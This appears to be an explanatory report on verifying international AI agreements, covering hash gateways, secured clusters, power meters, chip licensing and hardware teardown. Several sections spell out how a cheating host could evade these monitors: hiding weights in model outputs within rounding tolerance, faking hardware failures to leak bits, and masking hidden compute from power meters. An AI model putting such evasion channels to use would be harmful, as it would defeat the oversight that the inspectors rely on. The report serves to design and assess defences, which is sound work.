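Inspectors can check much of a host's work without receiving the underlying data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose giving the inspector only hashes of the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, while the host keeps the traffic itself. If the inspector later asks about a hash, the host has to produce data that match it, and it cannot in practice invent different data with the same hash.

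A hash conceals a long, unpredictable record very well, but an inspector who knows that a record must be one of a thousand standard commands can hash all thousand and look for the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it would prevent this. But whoever chooses the number could try different values until the hash ended in the bits of a hidden message, as in the signature channel that Simmons discovered. The host would therefore want to choose the number itself. The number and timing of the hashes may still show how much traffic there is.

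Hashes also oblige the host to store data that it might otherwise delete. Some AI companies offer customers a service that retains nothing, and a treaty might make that impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to reduce the risk:

- The host could delete data after a few days if the inspector found no discrepancies.
- Large customers could store their own data and submit them on request.
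- Small customers could be exempt.
- The inspector could choose a random sample of hashes, and the host would store only the matching data.

Each option makes the store less attractive to a thief but also leaves the inspector with less evidence.

When the inspector does need to examine the data, it could use a secured cluster of computers that it supplies and operates itself, so that it can trust the analysis. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals, supervise the operators and limit the output, ideally to a verdict such as "compliant". Cankaya and colleagues rely on such a cluster to examine the data behind the hashes, and power meters would probably need one too, to re-run parts of the declared work. Although a power meter records almost none of the host's secrets, the cluster needed to make its readings useful may have to hold the weights, the code and the data.

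The cluster keeps the secrets away from the inspector's staff by concentrating them in the inspector's hardware, so a dishonest guard or an overlooked connection could expose everything at once. A yes-or-no output reveals little, but it may not explain a suspicious result. A few kilobytes of detail would help the inspector but could also contain the training recipe. People who examine intermediate results will remember them. AI agents might do the same work and then have their memories erased, but the host would have to certify the erasure.

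Delaying disclosure protects secrets that lose their value quickly. Under Cankaya and colleagues' plan, if the traffic were encrypted inside the data centre, the host would store the keys and release them to the secured cluster only after the sessions ended, when nobody could use them to interfere with live traffic. Simmons had considered a similar delay for test-ban data.

Delay is much less useful for weights, which may stay valuable for months, or for medical records, which stay private for life. Delay also means the inspector may discover a violation after the forbidden model is in use. But the inspector could examine stored programs again when detection methods improve, and a host that knows this has more reason to comply.

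### The power to switch chips off

Some proposed devices would enforce the rules as well as monitor them. For example, a chip might need regular licences to work at full speed. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use. This would solve the problem of hidden data centres, which taps and meters cannot, because the chips there would stop being useful when their licences ran out. Ansari judges that this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and has no working prototype.

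Licensing AI chips arguably creates a danger that inspecting warheads did not. A warhead detector might leak a design or give a false result, but nobody built one to disable the warhead. A rival that controlled the licences for a country's AI chips could shut down hospital software, companies and military systems at the same time, perhaps in a crisis. Certification would therefore have to establish that the chips will keep running, in addition to covering safety and secrecy.

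The objection applies much less to passive devices, such as a current probe clamped around a cable, which cannot cut the power. But a device that all the traffic must pass through can stop that traffic, on command or by breaking down, even if its designers intended it only for monitoring. Keeping such devices off the internet would make it harder for an inspector to send a command to all of them at once.

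For devices that do have an off switch, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. How well this protects the host depends on what the chips do by default. Suppose there are five parties and every decision needs approval from four. If the chips run until they receive an order to stop, four parties must agree to stop them. If the chips stop unless they receive a new licence, any two parties can stop them by refusing to sign, so a rule meant to prevent abuse could make it easier. In general, if a licence needs k signatures from n parties, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips.

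The study also mentions a way to give the inspector information without a veto. A small, known group of the host's chips would issue the licences, and the inspector would monitor all communication with them. An unlicensed data centre would still stop working, and the inspector would see every licence the host granted. The host would have to protect these chips from sabotage and keep spares in secure places. If the host licensed a forbidden project, the inspector would know but could not stop it.

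Multi-party approval controls only the official command. It does not protect against a stolen key, a fault in the licensing circuit or a hidden command that bypasses the vote, so the host would have to search for all of these before certifying the device. Protection against tampering can add another risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A false alarm could destroy an honest host's chip without a vote.

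## AI monitoring without a jointly trusted processor

Equipment that copies and analyses an AI data centre's traffic needs a processor, and rival states have no accepted way to check a modern one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for verifying chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method is enough against a highly capable adversary. They therefore designed their gateway, which sends hashes of a data centre's traffic to the inspector, to work without a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own processors and checks what the other's processors send.

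The gateway is meant to stop a host from doing forbidden work on its chips and secretly sending out the results. For example, a host might train a banned model and hide the weights in ordinary answers to customers. In Simmons's test-ban work, the warden was the host, which feared that a rival's sensor would send hidden messages. Here the inspector also needs a warden, because the host may want to communicate secretly with its own computers. The host still worries that the equipment will leak its secrets to the inspector.

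### Inside the gateway

The gateway sits on every link between the AI chips and the outside world. Traffic from customers arrives encrypted, and the host normally decrypts it at the entrance. The gateway comes just after that point, so it handles readable data. It treats outgoing traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely. A computer opening a connection, for example, picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, which could carry almost 15 hidden bits. The gateway substitutes a random number and keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right computer.
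2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. Fixing the number and order of packets for each connection would close two similar channels.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes towards the inspector, over a separate optical fibre.
4. Equipment controlled by the host receives the hashes and sends them on at times of its own. This erases anything that the hash processor might have hidden in the timing or in the light itself.

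Whoever chose the random numbers in the first step could use them to send a message. If a fixed rule set the numbers, outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. The two sides therefore generate them together, using the same commit-and-reveal method by which several states could choose a detector at random. Each side contributes a string of bits, and they combine the strings by writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 from the host and 0110 from the inspector give 1101. They prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so each side can check that the gateway put the right number in each packet.

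Passive optical splitters make the other checks possible. The simplest kind is a pair of glass fibres fused so that light entering one continues along both, with no electronics or software. A splitter on the line to the inspector gives the host a copy of everything sent, and optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the host from interfering with the inspector's copy. The host recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and any difference would expose an unauthorised message. Another splitter after the host's re-timing equipment lets the inspector's hash processor confirm that the host passed the hashes on unchanged.

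| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that cleans the traffic | The inspector, to remove hidden messages | Both sides compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Random-number generators | Each side relies on its own | Neither side can control the combined result |
| Hash processor | The inspector, to record the traffic accurately | The host recalculates the hashes |
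| Re-timing equipment for the hashes | The host, to erase hidden signals | The inspector compares the hashes before and after |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both can inspect them |

This arrangement largely solves the host's certification problem for the hash processor, because every hash passes through the host even if the inspector has rigged the processor. The inspector is less well protected, because the processor stays on the host's site. A host that secretly replaced it could send hashes of harmless, invented traffic and later produce that traffic when challenged. The inspector would still need guards, cameras or inspections to rule this out.

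### What a random audit can find

If a fraction p of the host's records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, asking for the data behind their hashes, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the inspector makes 3,200 challenges, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than 3,200. If only 0.01 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 27 per cent, and the inspector would need 32,000 challenges to get back to 96 per cent.

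In a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, even 0.1 per cent of the work is as much as 100 chips could do. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every false record it picks. A weak examination lowers the odds of catching the host, as it does in the teardown of duplicate detectors. An inspector that recognised only half of the false records would catch the host about 80 per cent of the time.

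Hidden work that sends nothing out leaves no record to challenge. The audit addresses it indirectly, by checking whether the declared work is genuine and would have left the chips no time for other work. For this, the inspector also needs to know how much work the chips could have done.

The two sides have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable message, the token would be easy to guess, since a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. Larger groups also save storage, but the inspector then has to re-run more work for each challenge.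 With one hash a month, the inspector would have to re-run a month's work to check it.

Their storage estimate assumes the worst case, in which 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second and the gateway hashes each token separately. In a year, the inspector would accumulate 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the host 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Disks to store the host's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's price. Grouping tokens and compressing the data could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

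Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the gateway, not a tested device. Most of the parts have precedents. Stock exchanges use similar taps to record trading, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. The complete design still needs to be built, and then security specialists need to try to defeat it. A demonstration gateway would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for some months, plus fairly cheap parts.

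### Messages that could still get out

Cleaning the headers does nothing about hidden messages in the model's answers, which are the largest remaining channel. When an inspector re-runs a request, small rounding differences can change the result, so the inspector has to accept near matches. A host can exploit that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this comes to

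200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a host could send out a trillion 8-bit weights in less than three days. The estimate assumes that every chip generates text at full speed and that the host controls all the answers. Even at a hundredth of the rate, the transfer would take less than a year.

The host can send far less data by faking hardware failures. Each time it cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point, it can send about 13 bits. A data centre of this size would normally have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, so a host that stayed within the normal rate could send only about 1 kilobit a day. That is too little to steal or move a model, but enough to report which of several secret experiments worked.

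The gateway does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, because customers can type anything they like. It also has to be the only way for data to leave. Computers can leak data through radio signals, power lines or heat, and the host controls the building and might want to use these channels. Ruling them out would take thorough physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues do not cover.

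### Re-running AI work exactly

The rounding differences arise because chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds away each small number and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and their software changes the order depending on factors such as how many requests the chip is handling together.

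Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are predictable in most current systems. Repeated runs of ordinary, unmodified software gave results identical to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- the way the host divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chip processes together at each step

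A host can record all of this with little overhead, except in a few routines where parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These routines have become rare in inference.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. For one component of a small language model, it reproduced every intermediate number from all four types. For the more complicated attention component, it matched all 71 million numbers compared.

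The result matters for the gateway because requiring an exact match prevents a host from hiding a message in small differences that a looser check would allow. Running an undeclared request on the chip alongside the declared ones could also change the rounding, which would expose the host. But a host could still choose among several legitimate answers. Language models use random numbers to pick tokens, and a host free to choose those numbers could try several until the answer carried its message, just as a rigged sensor could try several signatures. The two sides could prevent this by generating the numbers with the same joint coin flip.

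Exact re-running also reduces the inspector's dependence on the host's type of chip, because other processors can imitate it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had already suggested such imitation, but an expert interviewed for the study warned that the computing overhead, a factor of about 10,000, would restrict the method to very small jobs. Random sampling keeps the job small. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need about three large server processors, or at least ten times as many with the overhead of imitating the chips. This estimate is based on the processors' rated speed, not a timed audit.

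The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token, although most leading models are of this type. Several such models did give identical results on repeated runs. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and only for inference. Training uses more of the routines whose order varies, so an inspector could not yet assume that a training run is exactly repeatable.

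### The secured cluster

The secured cluster that examines challenged data must give the inspector a truthful verdict and reveal nothing else. The lamp box beside a warhead has the same job, and the cluster raises the same dilemma. Cankaya and colleagues treat the cluster as outside the gateway's scope.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to solve the problem by repeating the work on different machines. The secured cluster would stand inside the host's site, cut off from all networks except a few controlled links. It would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different sources. An audit would work as follows:

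1. The inspector sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The host supplies the matching data, and splitters give each system the same copy.
3. Each system checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the declared work and tests whether it obeyed the rules.
4. The systems compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree.
5. The verdict passes through re-timing equipment like the gateway's, and both sides receive a copy.

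Each system also needs powerful AI chips, which nobody can fully check. Cankaya points out that researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. In the proposed design, a small, simple computer therefore controls the AI chips. It gives them the inputs that the host declared, then compares their output with the declared result. Because the chips don't receive the declared result, a sabotaged chip can't copy it and can match an honest declaration only by doing the calculation.

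This protects the inspector against some false results, but the cluster poses a greater risk to the host than the gateway does. The gateway's hash processor does one fixed task, whereas the cluster contains programmable computers, supplied by the inspector, that handle the host's secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the cluster could matter. A rigged computer could leak a bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. However, the cluster might fill only three racks, so the host could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

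Requiring the systems to agree also lets a cheating host block a finding that it committed a violation. Its own system could disagree whenever the others find one, and the host could then blame a fault. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, and the third system would show which of the other two was the outlier. Cankaya leaves open what happens next, so a treaty would have to specify it. The inspector's system also stays on the host's territory between audits. Cankaya expects cameras, sensors or guards from varied backgrounds to watch it continuously, in addition to the seals that protect it.

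### Taps that both sides have vetted

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a more traditional approach to network taps, in which all the parties would use the same design. It would be as simple as possible, published openly and perhaps developed jointly. The host would oversee manufacture, scan the finished taps, and tear down a random sample. The inspector would rely on suppliers it trusted, its own vetting, and tamper-evident enclosures, some of which it would inspect at random. Arms controllers proposed much the same remedies for warhead detectors, and the weakness is also the same, since every tap may share a flaw nobody recognises.

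The gateway has an advantage here because each side can check the other's output continuously and does not have to prove that a chip is clean. The advantage of vetted taps is that they could be placed between servers, where they would record more of the calculation itself. However, according to the study, nobody has worked out how to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

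For analysis, the study proposes the secured cluster described earlier, which puts the inspector's computers in a room the host controls. This is simpler than requiring three systems to agree, but the host has no computer of its own to check the verdict. Both designs depend on the host controlling every way out of the room.

### What a power meter cannot rule out

A power meter seems to avoid most of these difficulties, since every calculation uses energy and the meter doesn't need access to the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests how much hidden work a meter could rule out if the authentication problem were solved. It assumes that the meter is perfectly accurate, that nobody can forge its readings and that the declared work really ran.

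Even then, the meter constrains a cheating host only weakly, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the numbers involved and the precision of the calculation. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. In the worst case they calculated, declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity:

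- The host runs the declared work at the lowest energy cost, but the inspector has to allow for the highest. The difference of 1.09 picojoules per operation pays for hidden operations equal to about 90 per cent of the chip's capacity.
- The power that the chip uses for everything except calculation can vary by 41 watts, which pays for another 26 per cent.
- The chip is free for the other 58 per cent of the time and runs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so it has just enough time for the whole 116 per cent.

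This is an upper limit, since a host may not be able to achieve all the most favourable conditions at once. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of honest and cheating runs and hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The true worst case on this chip therefore lies between 41 and 116 per cent.

Further information lowers the limit. Each row below adds to the conditions above it:

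| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran at the declared precision | 116% of capacity |
| Re-running the declared work shows its energy cost, and the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed and use of memory | 34% |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI calculations that the team measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was already warm and loaded with data | 5.9% |

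The biggest improvements depend on three things a meter can't provide: re-running the work, knowing the clock speed, and an assumption about what the host wants to hide. Re-running the work requires a secured cluster or something like it, and would leave the limit at about 100 per cent if the clock speed were unknown. Nobody yet has a usable way to observe the clock, although an antenna beside the rack might work. If the final figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, which the team did not test, the hidden work could still equal the output of 5,900 chips.

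These limits concern how much computing is done. Changes in power over time may still help show what kind of work is running, as in the experiments on detecting training. The team took its readings from a counter inside the chip. An external meter would add its own calibration errors and include power lost in conversion and cooling, which would give a cheating host more room to hide computing.

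## Where the warhead precedents fail for AI chips

Arms controllers spent decades on problems like those that taps, power meters and secured clusters now raise. Baker (2023) finds this history encouraging and argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with certain preparations, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed.

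### The case for transfer

Baker reviewed non-proliferation treaties, American–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures, but weaker earlier systems did. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities it had declared to the IAEA. Baker then imagined AI chips with built-in monitoring, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and asked whether states would object more strongly to these than to nuclear inspections.

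Despite their concerns about secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors stand near covered warheads. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips would cost less than ten times as much as IAEA inspections, and might cost less than they do. Legal and cultural resistance weakened as states gained experience with inspections. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later inspected all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

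The argument depends on states developing secure, affordable ways of checking chips that protect the host's secrets, and on their starting early with a modest inspection system that they could later expand. The first of these amounts to solving the authentication and certification dilemma for AI chips. The nuclear record offers little evidence that this is possible, because the verification systems that worked well mostly avoided the dilemma. They relied on counting covered warheads, checking that objects were not nuclear, or sharing seismic data that everyone could read. No treaty has relied on an information barrier to measure a warhead. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has "no obvious analogues" for checking how somebody uses software or computer hardware. The argument is therefore much stronger on inspectors' access and costs than on the devices they would rely on.

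### A monitor inside the item

A warhead detector stands beside the warhead's container and has its own manufacturer. With on-chip monitoring, the chip being inspected is also the measuring instrument, as if the host's weapons laboratory had built a plutonium gauge into each warhead.

Which side should worry depends on who designed the chip. If a Chinese data centre uses American chips, the Chinese host has to look for leaks and hidden off switches. If it uses Chinese chips, American inspectors have to consider whether the logs are false. The designer also normally holds the key that authorises firmware updates, and could use it to replace monitoring software that both sides had approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats an untrusted designer as a harder problem than an untrusted factory. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chip matches its design and that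 the design has no backdoor.

Secretly changing a chip's design is difficult. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told the study's researchers that many employees would normally know about such a change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. This protects well against a rogue engineer, but less well against a government that can order the company to cooperate.

Keeping the monitor outside the chip is more practical. Each side can then choose suppliers it trusts for taps and power meters, and engineers can add them to existing data centres. As with warheads, the monitor is then separate from the item it inspects, but inspectors have to infer what the chip is doing from outside measurements.

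### Computation leaves no residue

A warhead measurement can be brief because the plutonium will still be there later. Inspectors can also detect some nuclear work after it has stopped. Baker reports that the IAEA found uranium particles from human activity at all three suspected sites it sampled in Iran. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. A monitor therefore has to be working when the violation happens, and the host may have it on site for months or years.

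Arms control has precedents for continuous monitoring. START let inspectors stay permanently outside certain missile factories and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. New START dropped this arrangement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests the reasons may have been its cost and greater trust between the two countries. But START's inspectors monitored the factory gate, so they did not see most of the secrets inside. A better answer for AI is to create the missing trace. The gateway would do this by sending hashes that let an inspector ask about past work. This would require the gateway, but not inspectors, to be there continuously.

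Inspectors also have to interpret the trace. A plutonium detector compares a mass with a threshold, but an inspector of AI chips may have to establish what a program does while the host tries to disguise it. The host could hide forbidden weights in ordinary output. It could also, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, generate training data inside the data centre, where a tap at the entrance would not record it. The final result could still be a green or red lamp, but the analysis would be far more complicated than a plutonium test, and inspectors would have to revise it as hosts found new disguises.

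The parties could simplify verification by checking only whether chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the host to turn chips off if inspectors could not get enough assurance about their use. Inspectors or approved devices would then confirm that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Confirming that chips are off reveals almost nothing about the host's models, and a simple meter could do much of the checking. But this would not help with chips that the treaty allows to keep running, and the draft is meant to let existing AI services continue.

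### Data-centre speeds and software updates

Simple electronics were promising for warhead detectors because radiation measurements can be slow. The vintage computer that Kütt and Glaser used recorded roughly 2,000 gamma rays a second. A tap between individual AI chips may have to handle a trillion bytes a second or more. Even if it stored only random samples, it would have to receive the data at full speed, which no processor with parts large enough to inspect by eye could do.

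Slow power meters avoid this problem, and the work on simple electronics may transfer well to them. But the inspector would still need fast computers to re-run the declared work, and these are much harder to authenticate than the meter.

Software updates create a different conflict, between fixing flaws quickly and checking the software carefully. The Trilateral Initiative's specialists wanted to keep a detector's programs in read-only memory, so that both sides could keep checking the same version. An AI data centre has to fix security flaws as people discover them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system in recent years. Each update to the monitoring software would need authentication and certification again. New START gave the host 30 days to decide whether to accept a new model of neutron detector,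 but a data centre may need to fix a flaw within hours if attackers already know about it, and rushing the approval could let in a hidden switch.

The monitoring software could be much smaller than Linux, which has millions of lines of code. Some programs that isolate users' work from each other on a shared computer have only tens of thousands, and a security expert interviewed for the study thought one of them could suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. A treaty could also let a technical committee approve updates. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, while changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer. Neither measure would repair a flaw in start-up code permanently written into the chip at the factory.

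### Sampling millions of chips

The number of AI chips seems a serious obstacle to verification, but it also makes random selection and teardown easier. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Factories make AI chips in large batches of the same design, inspectors can buy them, and an unused chip contains none of the host's models or data. Warhead inspectors, by contrast, have to order special copies of a detector and can't take home the one that measured a warhead. Sampling and teardown may therefore transfer to AI better than information barriers, which would have to analyse the host's secret programs.

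Suppose a host has a million chips and has altered 10,000 of them so that their logs leave out a forbidden training run. One chip in a hundred is altered. By the formula used earlier for detectors, 230 teardowns give the inspector a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $7 million. The other rows show what happens if the host alters fewer chips or the laboratory recognises only one altered chip in ten:

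| Altered chips in a million | Chance of recognising one | Teardowns for a 90% chance of detection | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 230 | $7 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2,300 | $69 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2,300 | $69 million |
| 1,000 | 10% | 23,000 | $690 million |

The costs exclude laboratory work, which could be considerable. The rows with a 10 per cent chance assume that the laboratory misses altered chips only by accident.

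The workload is more manageable if the inspector only has to look at the chips. In one of Baker's examples, inspectors would need to check 58,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100,000 illicit chips among 2.5 billion. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year.

A cheating host can choose how many chips to alter. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory might alter only part of a batch, so destroying a few chips to inspect them does not show that the rest are unaltered. An inspector looking for a large training run has some protection, because the host would have to alter thousands of chips to hide it. If better algorithms reduced the number needed from 10,000 to 1,000, the inspector would need ten times as many teardowns.

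Sampling helps much less with the host's certification. A single altered chip might be enough to leak a training recipe, and 230 teardowns from a million chips have about a one in 4,300 chance of including it. The host would do better to control every route by which data can leave the building.

Sampling has another advantage that teardowns of warhead detectors lacked. A host could secretly alter one detector after the inspector had selected it, but Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a government, to edit thousands of finished chips one by one. A change made at the factory is a more serious threat, and it would already be present when the inspector took a sample. The difficulty of editing finished chips protects their circuits but not their firmware, which a host might replace on thousands of chips after the sample had left.

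Inspectors also have to know which chips exist and receive the ones they select. Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, and inspectors can't sample chips they can't find. Even declared chips may be fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment that accuses three men of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A laboratory could then test whether each chip was real, and that test would be harder to fool than a check of the server's label.

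### What a laboratory can find in an advanced chip

To look for hidden circuits, a laboratory grinds or etches away a chip's layers, photographs each one with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the design or with a chip known to be genuine. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) judged this practical only for small numbers of chips. It also described changes to the silicon's chemical impurities as extremely difficult to find in large, advanced designs.

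Published tests on older chips suggest that detection gets harder as features shrink. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes a public collection of images and designs for chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. In an early analysis of it, all the missed changes and most of the false alarms involved the 28-nanometre generation. Ansari puts today's most advanced manufacturing below 7 nanometres. These results give little reason to think that a laboratory could rule out tampering with a leading AI chip, and the lower detection rate in the sampling example may be too high.

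A hidden circuit could also be a tiny part of the chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while each of the licensing circuits described earlier would use about 40,000. A malicious circuit of that size would make up about one two-millionth of the H100's transistors.

Chips are in large supply, so laboratories could inspect many copies of the same chip. A chip may have up to 100 layers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests grinding each copy down to a different layer so that the laboratory can photograph all the layers at once. This would be faster but more expensive, and it works best if the copies are identical. If only a few are altered, the laboratory may photograph the wrong layer of an altered chip and miss the change.

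Even with a perfect set of pictures, the inspector would still need to check that the layout matches the engineers' description of the circuit and that the description contains no backdoor. The study lists the first check as an open research problem.

### Company property and short-lived secrets

Many AI chips and models belong to private companies, whereas warheads belong to governments. A government can order its own forces to open a missile silo, but it may need new laws to gain access to a company's data centre. Companies may also fear that inspectors will pass secrets to competitors. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

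Civil nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. IAEA inspectors visit private nuclear companies, and the nuclear-armed states offered their commercial plants for inspection to ease fears that inspected countries would be at a disadvantage. According to a 1998 IAEA report quoted by Baker, there had been no substantiated disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. Private ownership therefore does not prevent inspection, but an AI company also has to protect its customers' messages and files. The chip's designer may be a separate company with its own secrets, and a full check would require it to disclose the design.

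AI secrets often lose their value faster than warhead designs, which can remain sensitive for decades. Ansari cites an assessment that Chinese AI models have become competitive within months of leading American releases. Delaying disclosure is therefore useful for some AI secrets, though it would do little to protect a warhead design.

Rapid progress also leaves less time to develop trusted equipment. Britain and Norway were still describing their information barrier as a research tool eight years after they began. If an AI monitor took that long and worked with only one type of chip, data centres might have replaced those chips before it was ready. A meter or tap that works with several generations of chips would be less likely to become obsolete in this way.

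### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and found that those most important for an international treaty were the least developed. Some of the ratings were:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, cloud companies' usage records, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
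| Needs research | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, hardware off switches |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a system that lets chips run only work approved by a verifier would take two to five years. They note that the verifier might need substantial access to the host's algorithms.

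Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could use to enforce its chip export controls within about a year. They gave their highest effectiveness rating to on-site inspections, random return requests and a location check based on signal delay. In the location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves the chip is nearby. All three help establish where chips are. They gave low and medium ratings to the two methods for checking what customers use the chips for.

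Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors, but only four included monitoring devices outside the chip. Ansari's April 2026 survey describes international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and identifies no treaty or official US–China text that calls for shared verification devices.
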